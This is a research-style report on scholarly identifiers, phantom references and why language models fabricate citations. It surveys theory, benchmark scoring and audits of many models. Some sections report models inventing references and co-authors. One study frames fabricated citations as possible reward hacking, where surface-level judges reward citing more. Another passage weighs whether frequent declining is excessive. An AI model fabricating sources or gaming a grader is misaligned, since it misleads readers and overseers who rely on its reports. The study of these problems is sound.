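Baglioni, Manghi and colleagues (2021), in *We Can Make a Better Use of ORCID*, looked for misuse by comparing ORCID records with publication data from more than 96,000 sources. They regard their figures as preliminary lower bounds, because their method relied mostly on matching names:

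| Problem | Share affected |
|---|---|
| One researcher with several records | 0.1% of records that list at least one work |
| A journal or institute registered as if it were a person | 0.00005% of those records |
| A publication that gives an iD which does not exist | 0.3% of all mentions of iDs in publication data |
| An iD attached to the wrong author at least once | 0.5% of records that list at least one work |

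Searching ORCID for "escorts" had returned some fake records, which mostly advertised websites, but Baglioni and colleagues could not estimate how many fake records there were in total. Researchers who have two ORCID records can declare one redundant and redirect it to the other.

Many of the wrong iDs got into the data because a repository let people type them by hand. One article gave the iD 0000-0001-2345-6754, which has the right form and a correct final check digit but belonged to nobody at the time. A lookup would catch this error, but not the iD of a co-author or stranger attached to the wrong name, because that iD belongs to a real researcher.

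### Numbers from publishers

National and regional agencies assign blocks of ISBNs to publishers, who give a separate number to each edition and format, so the paperback and hardback of one novel have different numbers. An ISBN therefore identifies what the Library Reference Model calls a manifestation.

The last digit of an ISBN is a check on the others. IFLA (2024), the international library federation that maintains the Library Reference Model, gives the example of 978-0-375-50291-0, Random House's 2001 edition of *Seabiscuit* by Laura Hillenbrand. Multiplying the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives 100. The final digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten, so it is 0. This catches any single mistyped digit, but one in ten numbers made up at random will pass, and a number that passes may belong to a different book or to none.

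A genuine ISBN doesn't prove that the book came out, since publishers assign numbers in advance and sometimes cancel the book. If a publisher prints the wrong number, it can't recall the copies already sold. Library records therefore have a place for cancelled and invalid ISBNs, so readers who search for the printed number can still find the book.

Crossref's members, mostly publishers, register DOIs for their own publications and are responsible for the accompanying data. Crossref's *About the Metadata quality improvements category* states that Crossref does not correct this data directly. If a reader reports a misspelled author name, Crossref contacts the publisher. In the NACO file, by contrast, any member may correct any heading. A draft of Crossref's rules for members forbids authors to register their own preprints unless they are responsible for the repository, so there is always an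 organisation between the author and the register. That organisation decides how carefully to check submissions.

One of Crossref's automatic checks compares the description in each new record with those already registered and alerts the member if two are very similar. The member can then mark one DOI as an alias of the other. Crossref's *Double trouble with DOIs* measured how many duplicates remain unmarked, using up to 1,000 journal articles from each of 590 large members. Of 524,496 DOIs, 4,240 (0.8%) had an unmarked duplicate, and in 85% of these cases the same member had registered both.

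Duplicates were more common than average at some publishers. They made up 36% of the sample from University of California Press. For the American Bryological and Lichenological Society, which publishes on mosses and lichens, 41% of the sampled articles also had a DOI from JSTOR, a digital archive of journals, and JSTOR had registered its DOIs first. A reference with either DOI is correct, but a program that compares it only with the other DOI's record could report an error.

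A genuine DOI can also fail. Crossref's *DOIs unambiguously and persistently identify published trustworthy citable online scholarly literature* describes one that its owner published well before registering it. In September 2012 alone, people tried to follow that DOI 254 times without success.

Registration does not prove that the named authors exist. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a preprint on SSRN that seemed to be a reworded copy of a paper she had written with two colleagues. None of its six named authors existed, although three were listed with the same affiliations as O'Brien and her co-authors. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that the copies seem designed to inflate other people's citation counts. One of O'Brien's colleagues found 15 fake papers on SSRN that cited a single conference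 paper, and SSRN has since removed them all. While they were online, a reference to one of them would have led to a real document with the stated authors and title.

### Whether a fictitious author exists

Cataloguers have argued for years over fictional authors. Geronimo Stilton, a fictional mouse, is the credited author of a popular series of children's books. The rules before RDA accepted Lemony Snicket as an author because that is a human writer's pen name, but they did not accept Stilton. RDA originally allowed both. Not every cataloguer was comfortable with this. LaBare, a librarian in Utah, asked colleagues on a mailing list how the rules could justify treating Thea Stilton, another character in the series, as the author of a comic book with several human creators.

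The Library Reference Model, by contrast, defines a person as "an individual human being" and restricts the category to people who live or are assumed to have lived. Cataloguers don't need strict proof that someone existed, only general acceptance that the person was probably historical. Homer and Pythagoras therefore count as persons, but Merlin, Miss Marple and Kermit the Frog do not. Under this model, the name "Geronimo Stilton" on a cover can only be a pseudonym for one or more human beings.

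The JSC Working Group on Fictitious Entities objected while IFLA was still drafting the model. Its paper *Fictitious and other entities in RDA and the consolidated FR models* (2015) argues that a child should be able to find all the books by Geronimo Stilton in a library, and that cataloguers have no business deciding who is real. To do so, they would need a view on Odin, on the angel who revealed the Quran to Muhammad, and on Congo, a chimpanzee who painted in the 1950s under the supervision of the zoologist Desmond Morris. The group wanted cataloguers to follow what the publication presents and record persons "purported to exist".

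IFLA's narrower definition has its own advantages. It fits the data model museums use, and it defines an agent as something that can hold rights and be accountable for what it does, which excludes fictional characters such as a mouse in a story.

Because of the dispute, American practice now differs from RDA's international text. Grzegorski (2024), in *Proposal to add glossary definitions for fictitious entity and non-human entity*, suggested defining a fictitious entity as one "external to RDA" that users may consider an invention of a human mind. The committee in charge of RDA approved the proposal, with amendments, that November. But the Library of Congress and the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, in a joint policy published in RDA Toolkit, instruct cataloguers to describe a fictitious entity as an agent and not as something external to RDA. That policy was in place by October 2025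 and is unchanged in the version of July 2026. Two libraries that follow RDA can therefore differ on whether to catalogue Stilton as a person.

For checking references, the working group's approach works better. A correct reference to a Geronimo Stilton book names Stilton as its author, and a checker that required a human author would reject it. But the approach also accepts the six names on the SSRN preprint, because the document presents them as its authors. A journal editor who wants to invite one of the six to review a paper needs IFLA's definition. A register used for both purposes should record separately that the name appears on a publication and that somebody has confirmed a person behind it.

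Works cause less trouble because, in IFLA's model, a work comes into existence only with its first expression. A lost play therefore counts as a work, but a title that a chatbot made up does not.

### When a search finds nothing

Librarians now regularly have to decide whether something a reader wants exists. In 2025, special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI and not checked. The list credited invented books to real authors, and readers went to their libraries to ask for them. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, describes his routine in 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*. He first searches his own library's catalogue for the title and then WorldCat, OCLC's combined catalogue of libraries around the world. If neither has it, he becomes suspicious and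 asks where the reader heard of it, and the answer is often a chatbot.

Kristan doesn't treat a failed search as proof that a work doesn't exist. WorldCat may lack zines (small self-published magazines), broadcasts and ephemera such as leaflets. A failed search for an ordinary book from a commercial publisher is stronger evidence, because some library has usually bought a copy.

Suppose a library gets 200 requests for unfamiliar trade books, of which 100 are invented, and WorldCat contains 98 of the 100 real ones. A search will fail for 102 titles, and 98% of those will be inventions. If the requests are for zines instead, and WorldCat contains only 20 of the 100 real ones, the search will fail for 180 titles, of which 56% are inventions. That is barely more than the 50% among all the requests, so the librarian learns almost nothing from a failed search.

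A checker therefore needs to know how well the register covers the kind of work it is looking for. When a work is invented, the only description of it is usually the model's own reference. A failed search is close to conclusive evidence of invention if the model describes the work as an article in a major medical journal, but only weak evidence if it describes the same work as an unpublished report by a regional health board.

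A register may also lack a recent article because its publisher has not registered the DOI yet, or a recent book because libraries have not catalogued it yet. When a careful search finds no match, it can at best return a no-match outcome, "no entry in the register fits", with a list of what was searched and when. NACO cataloguers record roughly this in field 675.

These checks take time. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, had expected requests for non-existent articles to decline as more people learned about the problem, but they have kept coming. Medical librarians have discussed searching Google Scholar for the exact title as a further check, but Ojala warns that this isn't foolproof because invented references turn up there too.

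### How citations create entries

False entries spread through copying long before chatbots. In 1887 the Czech physician Jaroslav Hlava published a paper on dysentery whose title began "O úplavici", meaning "about dysentery". Somebody who didn't know Czech took the title for the author's name. According to Ojala, writers kept crediting "O. Uplavici" until a correction in 1938.

More recently, Elsevier's instructions for authors included a sample reference to an article that never existed, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, supposedly from volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* in 2000. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistician at Leiden, noticed it because a former colleague had almost the same surname as the first author. He could not find the article, and a journal with nearly the same title had started only in 2002.

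By October 2017, 398 publications in the Web of Science citation index had cited a nonexistent article. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) traced most of the citations to a conference template that ended with the article as a sample reference. Authors typed their text over the template, and some forgot to delete the reference. Nearly 90% of the citing papers were in conference proceedings, and almost two thirds of those were in Elsevier's Procedia series. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake.

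Leftover text does not explain all of the phantom's citations. Harzing could read twelve of the twenty most-cited papers that cited it, and eight of them used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. She suspects that numbered references, perhaps together with a fault in the typesetting software, made the error hard to see. In *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) found that the phantom had passed 500 citations. Google Scholar showed 1,180 in November 2020, according to Books We Read (2020), a Rutgers University blog.

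Whether such citations become entries depends on the index. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that a citation index collects publications, extracts their references, matches each reference to a work in its database, and counts the matches. An index can ignore references that match nothing, but Google Scholar creates entries labelled "citation" for at least some of them, using details from the papers that cite the work. This lets Google Scholar count citations to real works it doesn't index, including some of Tay's blog posts, but it also gives invented works an entry and a citation count.

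One invented article that Tay examined had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have made the original error, although Tay doubts that the dates on such poor-quality papers are reliable. The entry can then spread to other systems. Some publishing platforms automatically link each reference to the reader's library. The link opens a page that looks like a catalogue record and may offer to order a copy. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it answered that the article existed and linked to another journal's page, which only cited it.

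Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open indexes, appear to avoid this by showing only references that match a work they already contain. This keeps invented works out, but if the matching is too loose, an invented reference counts as a citation of a real work with a similar title. Something like this happened to Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that Google Scholar notified him of a citation in the *International Dental Journal*. He did not recognise the reference, but its title resembled one he had given a preprint in 2021.

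These entries also make the problem harder to measure. According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues looked for doubtful titles in databases that included Google Scholar when they audited medical papers. Unless they excluded entries based only on citations, they would have counted an invented article as real if enough people had already cited it.

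## Training models not to invent references

A closed-book model's references depend entirely on its training, which has two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They usually start by having it imitate sample answers, and then reward the answers that people or software rate highly.

### The singleton rate

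Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name, or an article's title from its authors' names. Facts like these are arbitrary, so a model that has not seen one can only guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a well-trained base model will get a certain share of such facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that answer questions and may abstain. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

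The result depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, a model's error rate satisfies this bound:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and E is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question, such as 364 for a birthday. If E varies between questions, the smallest value counts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely with the total the training data gives to those answers. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

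Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training text, are used to estimate how much the model has never seen, and are not themselves the errors. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample occur only once, the sample has probably missed many others. A calibrated model answers questions about the missing facts at roughly the rate found in its training text, and nearly all of those answers are wrong.

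Suppose a corpus mentions 100 million works, 20 million of them once and the other 80 million ten times each on average. That makes 820 million mentions, so the singleton rate is 20/820, or 2.4%. A question about a title has so many plausible wrong answers that 2/E is practically zero, and the term with N comes to 0.55%. A perfectly calibrated model has a δ of zero, so its error rate is at least 1.9%. The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model can stay below about 2.5%, so the bound is fairly tight.

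In a simpler example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts appear only once, so a base model gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds only if the 20% is a share of all mentions. If a fifth of works appear once and every other work appears at least twice, the singleton rate, which is the share of mentions that go to works appearing once, is at most 11.1%.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about each work as often as the training text mentions it. People who ask mostly about obscure works should expect more errors than the bound suggests.

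### Why references should be an easier case

Kalai and Vempala doubted that singletons explain invented references. Authors want people to read their work, so even an article that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes. They therefore expected few singletons among publications, except perhaps those from the last day or so, and concluded that pretraining creates no statistical need to invent titles. They suggested limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model must store much more than titles. The *Nature* version keeps this view and adds that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles compiled from the same training text.

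A more general bound by Kalai and colleagues covers this case. It uses a test with equal numbers of genuine references and plausible inventions, in which the model counts a reference as genuine if it gives that reference more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when it writes references is at least twice its error rate on this test. If it misjudges 5% of the references, at least about 10% of those it writes will be wrong. The bound holds whatever causes the misjudgements, so it also applies to a model that saw a title fifty times in training and still retained it badly.

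Evidence on citation counts supports the capacity explanation. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computing topics and checked all 100 records by hand in Google Scholar. The model had invented 19 of them. The other 81 resembled the genuine records more closely as the logarithm of the paper's citation count rose (a correlation of 0.75). Above about 1,000 citations, they matched the genuine records almost word for word.

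Accuracy continues to improve into the hundreds of citations, which suggests that singletons are not the whole problem. If they were, it should level off after the first few mentions. However, the sample is small and comes from one model and one field. Niimi also reports that the more-cited half of the records scored higher than the less-cited half, but this comparison is weaker because invented papers have no citations and so probably fell into the less-cited half automatically.

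Fame also affects which works a model cites. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field.

Results for recent publications are harder to interpret. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and every model invented more when asked for recent ones. That fits both explanations, because a new article has had less time to collect mentions and may have come out after the training data ends.

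More training text would help with works that a model has seen too rarely, but it can't solve the whole problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, however much data it has seen and whether or not it is calibrated. Their proof assumes that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and a model composing a title is in roughly that position. The result does not apply to a model that only repeats what it has seen.

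### Making abstention pay

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models encourage guessing instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its grading instructions may lead graders to score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented facts.

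Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. The figures come from the *Nature* version and cover 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer, per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with errors penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

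Judged only on accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it makes nearly four times as many errors as the other. Subtracting just a tenth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each question should state what an error costs. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold given in the instructions. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

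p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for giving a reference is above zero only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong reference is 3 points, so a reference with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points. A threshold of zero means no penalty, which is how most benchmarks work now.

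*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test of a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the safer version lower. When the prompt stated a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Stating a penalty did not cure overconfidence, though. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

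The experiment changed how finished models were prompted and scored, but did not retrain them. Using the rule to train a model on references would also require someone to decide which references are wrong. An automatic grader would look each one up in a register and penalise genuine works missing from it. A model trained this way might learn to avoid regional reports and small-press books, and to rely even more on famous papers.

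If a model is sure of a paper's title and first author but not of the co-authors, it should give only the title and first author. A grader that marks each reference as either right or wrong gives the model no incentive to do this. Niimi's prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but the model still supplied wrong co-authors for real papers.

### Signals inside the model

A model can follow a confidence threshold only if it has information about how likely its answers are to be right. Several studies reviewed by Kalai and Vempala found such information in models' internal activity, token probabilities or answers to follow-up questions. Post-training can make this information less reliable. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of GPT-4, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the post-trained model's did not. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*,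 Vempala blames post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced one signal of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Patterns of activity that lead the model to decline are on by default, and patterns that respond to familiar names switch them off. This goes wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The paper is real, so checking only that it exists would not catch the mistake.

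In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether the internal activity of Tülu-3-8B, a small open-weight assistant, differs between real and fabricated citations. Naboulsi used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and measured how often it ranked a random citation from one group above a random citation from the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

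The first probe learned to separate true statements from false ones on general subjects and did so very well, scoring 0.947. On citations it scored 0.434, which is within the range of scores from probes Naboulsi trained on scrambled labels. A second probe, trained directly on real and fabricated citations, scored 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. A probe for difficulty scored only 0.522, so the second probe was not just detecting hard questions. This model's activity therefore contains information about whether a citation is fabricated, but a general detector of falsehood misses it. Naboulsi does not conclude that the model in any sense knows a citation is fake. The result comes from one small, compressed model, and nobody has shown that developers can use the signal to prevent fabrication.

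Repetition is a cruder signal that needs no access to the model's internals. Naser ran each prompt three times and found that 88.9% of the references a model gave at least twice were real. The safeguard in the *Nature* experiment also relies on models being more consistent about things they have learned well.

### Fabrication rates across 26 models

Maxim Topaz's team, which carried out the audit of published medical papers, has also measured what models produce without search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked each model to supply the missing reference in full, including a DOI or PubMed identifier. The team had earlier identified 50 of the removed references as fabricated, and the other 19 were real. The models came from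 eight developers and dated from March 2023 to May 2026.

The team searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and reviewed near matches by hand. A reference was "verifiable" if its title matched a real work and at least one identifier led to that work. It was "fabricated" if no index had the title. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated and 30.9% verifiable. Another 12.0% had a real title but no identifier that led to the work, and models declined in the remaining 1.7%. Some of the identifiers belonged to unrelated papers. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

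The share of references that were fabricated ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model that produced no verifiable references. Among each developer's models, the smallest one tested had the fewest verifiable references. Whether a model was open-weight mattered less. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6% of its references, a lower share than ten of the fifteen proprietary models did, while OpenAI's two open-weight models fabricated 78.6% and 89.2%.

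A model that finds the right paper can still get its authors wrong:

| Model | Verifiable references | Authors right in verifiable references | Every field right, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

In verifiable references, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%. The author list was right in only 51.7%. When it was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and invented the others. One likely reason is that many texts shorten the list to "et al.", so the first author's name appears next to the title far more often than the fifth author's. Although all of these references passed the check for existence, only 48.3% were correct in every field.

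Opus 4.8 has a low fabrication rate largely because it often declined to answer. It declined 52.1% of the prompts, saying it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3% of the prompts and fabricated 13.0% of its references. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the prompts, and all the other models declined fewer than 3%.

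The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues can be used to compare the two strategies. Suppose a real title scores one point, a fabricated one loses three (the 75% threshold), and declining scores zero. Per 100 prompts, Opus 4.8 then scores about 7 and Sonnet 4.5 about 45, so Opus 4.8 seems to abstain too often. If every field has to be right, however, Sonnet 4.5 scores below −200, far less than the zero it would get by declining every prompt. A reader who wants a lead to follow up would therefore prefer Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, but someone who plans to paste the reference into a paper would be better off with a model that declines.

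Abstaining may also have been the best response to many of these passages. Where the original reference was fabricated, there may be no real work that supports the sentence, and Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the references that models supplied were relevant. They also tested whether models were repeating published fabrications and found that the models almost never did. The new titles had little in common with the published ones, and only 0.1% of identifiers overlapped. For now, models seem to invent new false references more than they learn old ones from contaminated text.

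Naser audited 69,557 citations and found lower rates than Topaz and colleagues did for some of the same kinds of model, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser asked for references on a topic, which lets a model choose works it has seen often, while Topaz and colleagues asked for a source for one particular sentence. Xu and colleagues also let models choose within a topic, and could not match about half of the titles they collected.

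Newer models do not always fabricate less. Among small models in Naser's tests, the fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. In the 26-model study, the five models first released in 2026 did better than the full group, with 35.3% of responses fabricated and 31.8% correct in every field. Developers have released stronger models since May 2026, and these may fabricate less.

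### What changes during post-training

Kalai and Vempala expected post-training to reduce hallucination but make calibration somewhat worse. In Naboulsi's main experiments, fabricated citations became far more common after post-training. The experiments used twelve checkpoints (versions saved at successive stages of training) that developers had released for three families of open-weight models. Each family had a base model, a version trained to imitate sample answers, a version trained on preference data from people or software, and the final release.

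Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. In each subject, a third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct source. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. This produced 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in five databases, and a language model with web search rechecked those the databases could not confirm.

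On the obscure works, the estimated probability that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones. Adding three more checkpoints, for a total of fifteen, changed these estimates to 8.1% and 44.8%. Most of the rise had happened by the end of the imitation stage.

The base models rarely cited anything, and Naboulsi counted an answer without citations as free of fabrication, so their low rates do not show that they avoided inventing references when they did cite. Only 5.3% of answers from the base version of OLMo-2 included a citation, compared with 76.3% from its final version. Part of the rise in fabrication therefore occurs because post-trained models cite more.

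Among the twelve checkpoints, asking for citations raised the post-trained models' fabrication rate from 34.2% under the neutral prompt to 73.7%. Asking for a long answer raised it only to about 45%, so length explains little of the effect. In the three original base models, asking for citations reduced fabrication from 9.0% to 0.8%. In Qwen2.5-72B, a fourth base model in the larger group, it increased fabrication from 47.8% to 71.7%. Naboulsi could not explain why this model behaved like the post-trained ones.

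Naser similarly found that whether models cite sources depends on the request. When a question did not ask for references, none of the ten commercial models gave a formal citation in any of 3,030 responses. Wording can also discourage citations. In Naboulsi's data, 67.7% of answers to the neutral prompt contained a citation, compared with 31.9% of answers to a prompt stating that uncertainty was preferable to a wrong citation.

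Naboulsi hypothesized that fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. An answer with sources looks better supported, and a rater who does not look them up will reward false ones as much as real ones. Before collecting data, Naboulsi registered a prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure works, where the model is unlikely to produce the right source and inventing one would increase its reward the most.

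Contrary to the prediction, the rise on obscure works was not significantly steeper than on well-known ones with twelve checkpoints. That test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so it could have missed a real one by chance. The larger group raised the chance of detection to 83%, and there the estimated rise was slightly less steep on obscure works.

Another experiment supports part of the hypothesis. Naboulsi built a simple automatic judge that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the names looked, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred the final model's answer to the base model's in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6%, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations. Such a judge would therefore reward a model for citing more, whether or not the sources are real.

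None of this shows that rewards caused the fabrication, because Naboulsi only observed models that other people had already trained. To establish the cause, Naboulsi would have had to change the reward during training and compare the results. Obedience could explain the same findings, since a model that has learned to do as users ask will supply two citations on request even if it has no real ones to give. The timing favours this explanation, because most of the rise came while the models were imitating sample answers, before developers applied any preference rewards.

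The exact rates are uncertain too. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, working alone, the automated checks caught 78% of the fabrications, and about a fifth of the citations they labelled fabricated were real. The models all had 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger systems that most people use.

### Rewarding references that exist

If careless raters reward models for citing more, developers could instead reward only real citations. Three recent training methods do something like this for models that retrieve documents before answering, but they differ in what the reward depends on.

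*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, has the weakest check against invented references. The model gains a point if the citations in its text exactly match the identifiers in its own reference list, and loses one otherwise. This encourages tidy formatting, but the model can still gain the point by citing an invented work, as long as it also lists that work in its references.

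*DR Tulu* (2025) uses a stronger check for models that write long research reports. One part of its reward is the share of cited identifiers that match a document the model has retrieved. For another part, a language model judges whether the cited passages support each claim. An answer with no citations gets zero for the first part, the same as one whose citations are all false. The second part softens this by giving full credit to claims that don't need a source.

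*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the correct paper for a missing citation. The model reads the passage, searches for candidates and selects one of the papers it has found. It makes eight attempts at each passage. An attempt earns a reward only if the final choice is correct, so choosing a real but irrelevant paper earns nothing. Training then increases the likelihood of the more successful attempts.

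In principle, developers could train a closed-book model in the same way by looking up each of its references in a register. For an obscure work, though, all eight attempts would probably be wrong and earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. If abstaining earned more than a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and the model declined to answer in just one attempt, that attempt would earn more than the other seven. Training would then make the model more likely to decline and less likely to invent a reference, though it still wouldn't know the correct one.

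## Retrieving records and copying them unchanged

A closed-book model that declines to give a reference avoids inventing one, but its user still doesn't have the real reference. Developers therefore connect models to search engines and databases, so that the model can read a record of the work before writing the reference. How much this helps depends on whether the search finds the right record and whether the model copies it unchanged.

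### From a question to a reference

Suppose the student looking for Kellner and Brandt's 2014 article on ants in alpine meadows asks a model that has a search tool. Researchers call the process retrieval-augmented generation, and its simplest form has four steps:

1. The model turns the request into a query, such as "Kellner Brandt ants seeds alpine".
2. A search engine compares the query with the documents in its index, either by their words or by numerical representations of their meaning, and returns the closest ones.
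3. Software adds the text of these results to the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on when it predicts the next token.
4. The model writes its answer.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare retrieval to answering with the book open. The model no longer depends on imprecise recall of an obscure article, because the article's record is in its input.

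In the last step, however, the model still writes one token at a time. A record in the context makes "2014" by far the most likely year, but nothing forces the model to write it. (Software can also block wrong tokens while the model writes, which is a separate technique.)

A reference can therefore go wrong at several steps. If the model skips the search, it is working closed-book again. If the search returns only Kellner's 2011 article on lowland forest, or returns both articles and the model picks the wrong one, the reference is misidentified. If the model finds the right record but adds a co-author or changes the page numbers when copying it, the reference is corrupted.

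### How accurate references are with web search

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania measured these errors. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the titles and first authors of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They asked for an entry for each paper in BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store references. They then compared up to nine fields of each entry with database records. If a paper had both a preprint and a published version, they accepted the details of either.

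The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. About eight fields apply to each entry, so if errors fell at random, fewer than a quarter of the entries would be fully correct. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain entries. Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, gave a partly correct value for 3.5%, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from a different paper.

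The 50.9% depends on how strictly one compares the fields. The test graded titles harshly, marking 13.9% as only partly correct, mostly because of small differences in formatting. It graded authors leniently, passing any author list with the correct surname for the first author, which the request had already supplied. When every surname had to match, author accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

How well known a paper was made more difference than its subject or the choice of model:

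| Papers | Fields right, all models | Entries right in every field, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Popular (the most cited, 2010–2022) | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited (2015–2025) | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent (2025–2026) | 65.0% | 23–39% |

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the fall of 27.7 percentage points from popular to recent papers to models often finding the right paper but writing its details from memory instead of copying them from the page. One of Gemini's entries looks like an example. It had the right authors, title, year and conference for a well-known 2012 paper on social networks, but gave the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The page range is the right length but starts nine pages too early, which would be an odd mistake to make when copying from a record.

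But memory can't explain the whole fall. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 and only 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training knowledge ended in October 2024, before any of them appeared. More likely, search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers properly. Gemini, which uses Google's search, lost only 9.7 points between popular and recent papers, while Claude lost 38.7. The companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a detail from a page or produced it from memory, so outsiders can't measure how much copying and memory each contribute.

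Skipped searches were a minor problem. The models searched for 97.4% of the entries. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them popular, and got 85.1% of their fields right, compared with 91.7% for popular papers overall. Consulting more sources didn't guarantee better results. Gemini was the most accurate model, though it consulted a median of 8 sources per entry and GPT-5 consulted 50.

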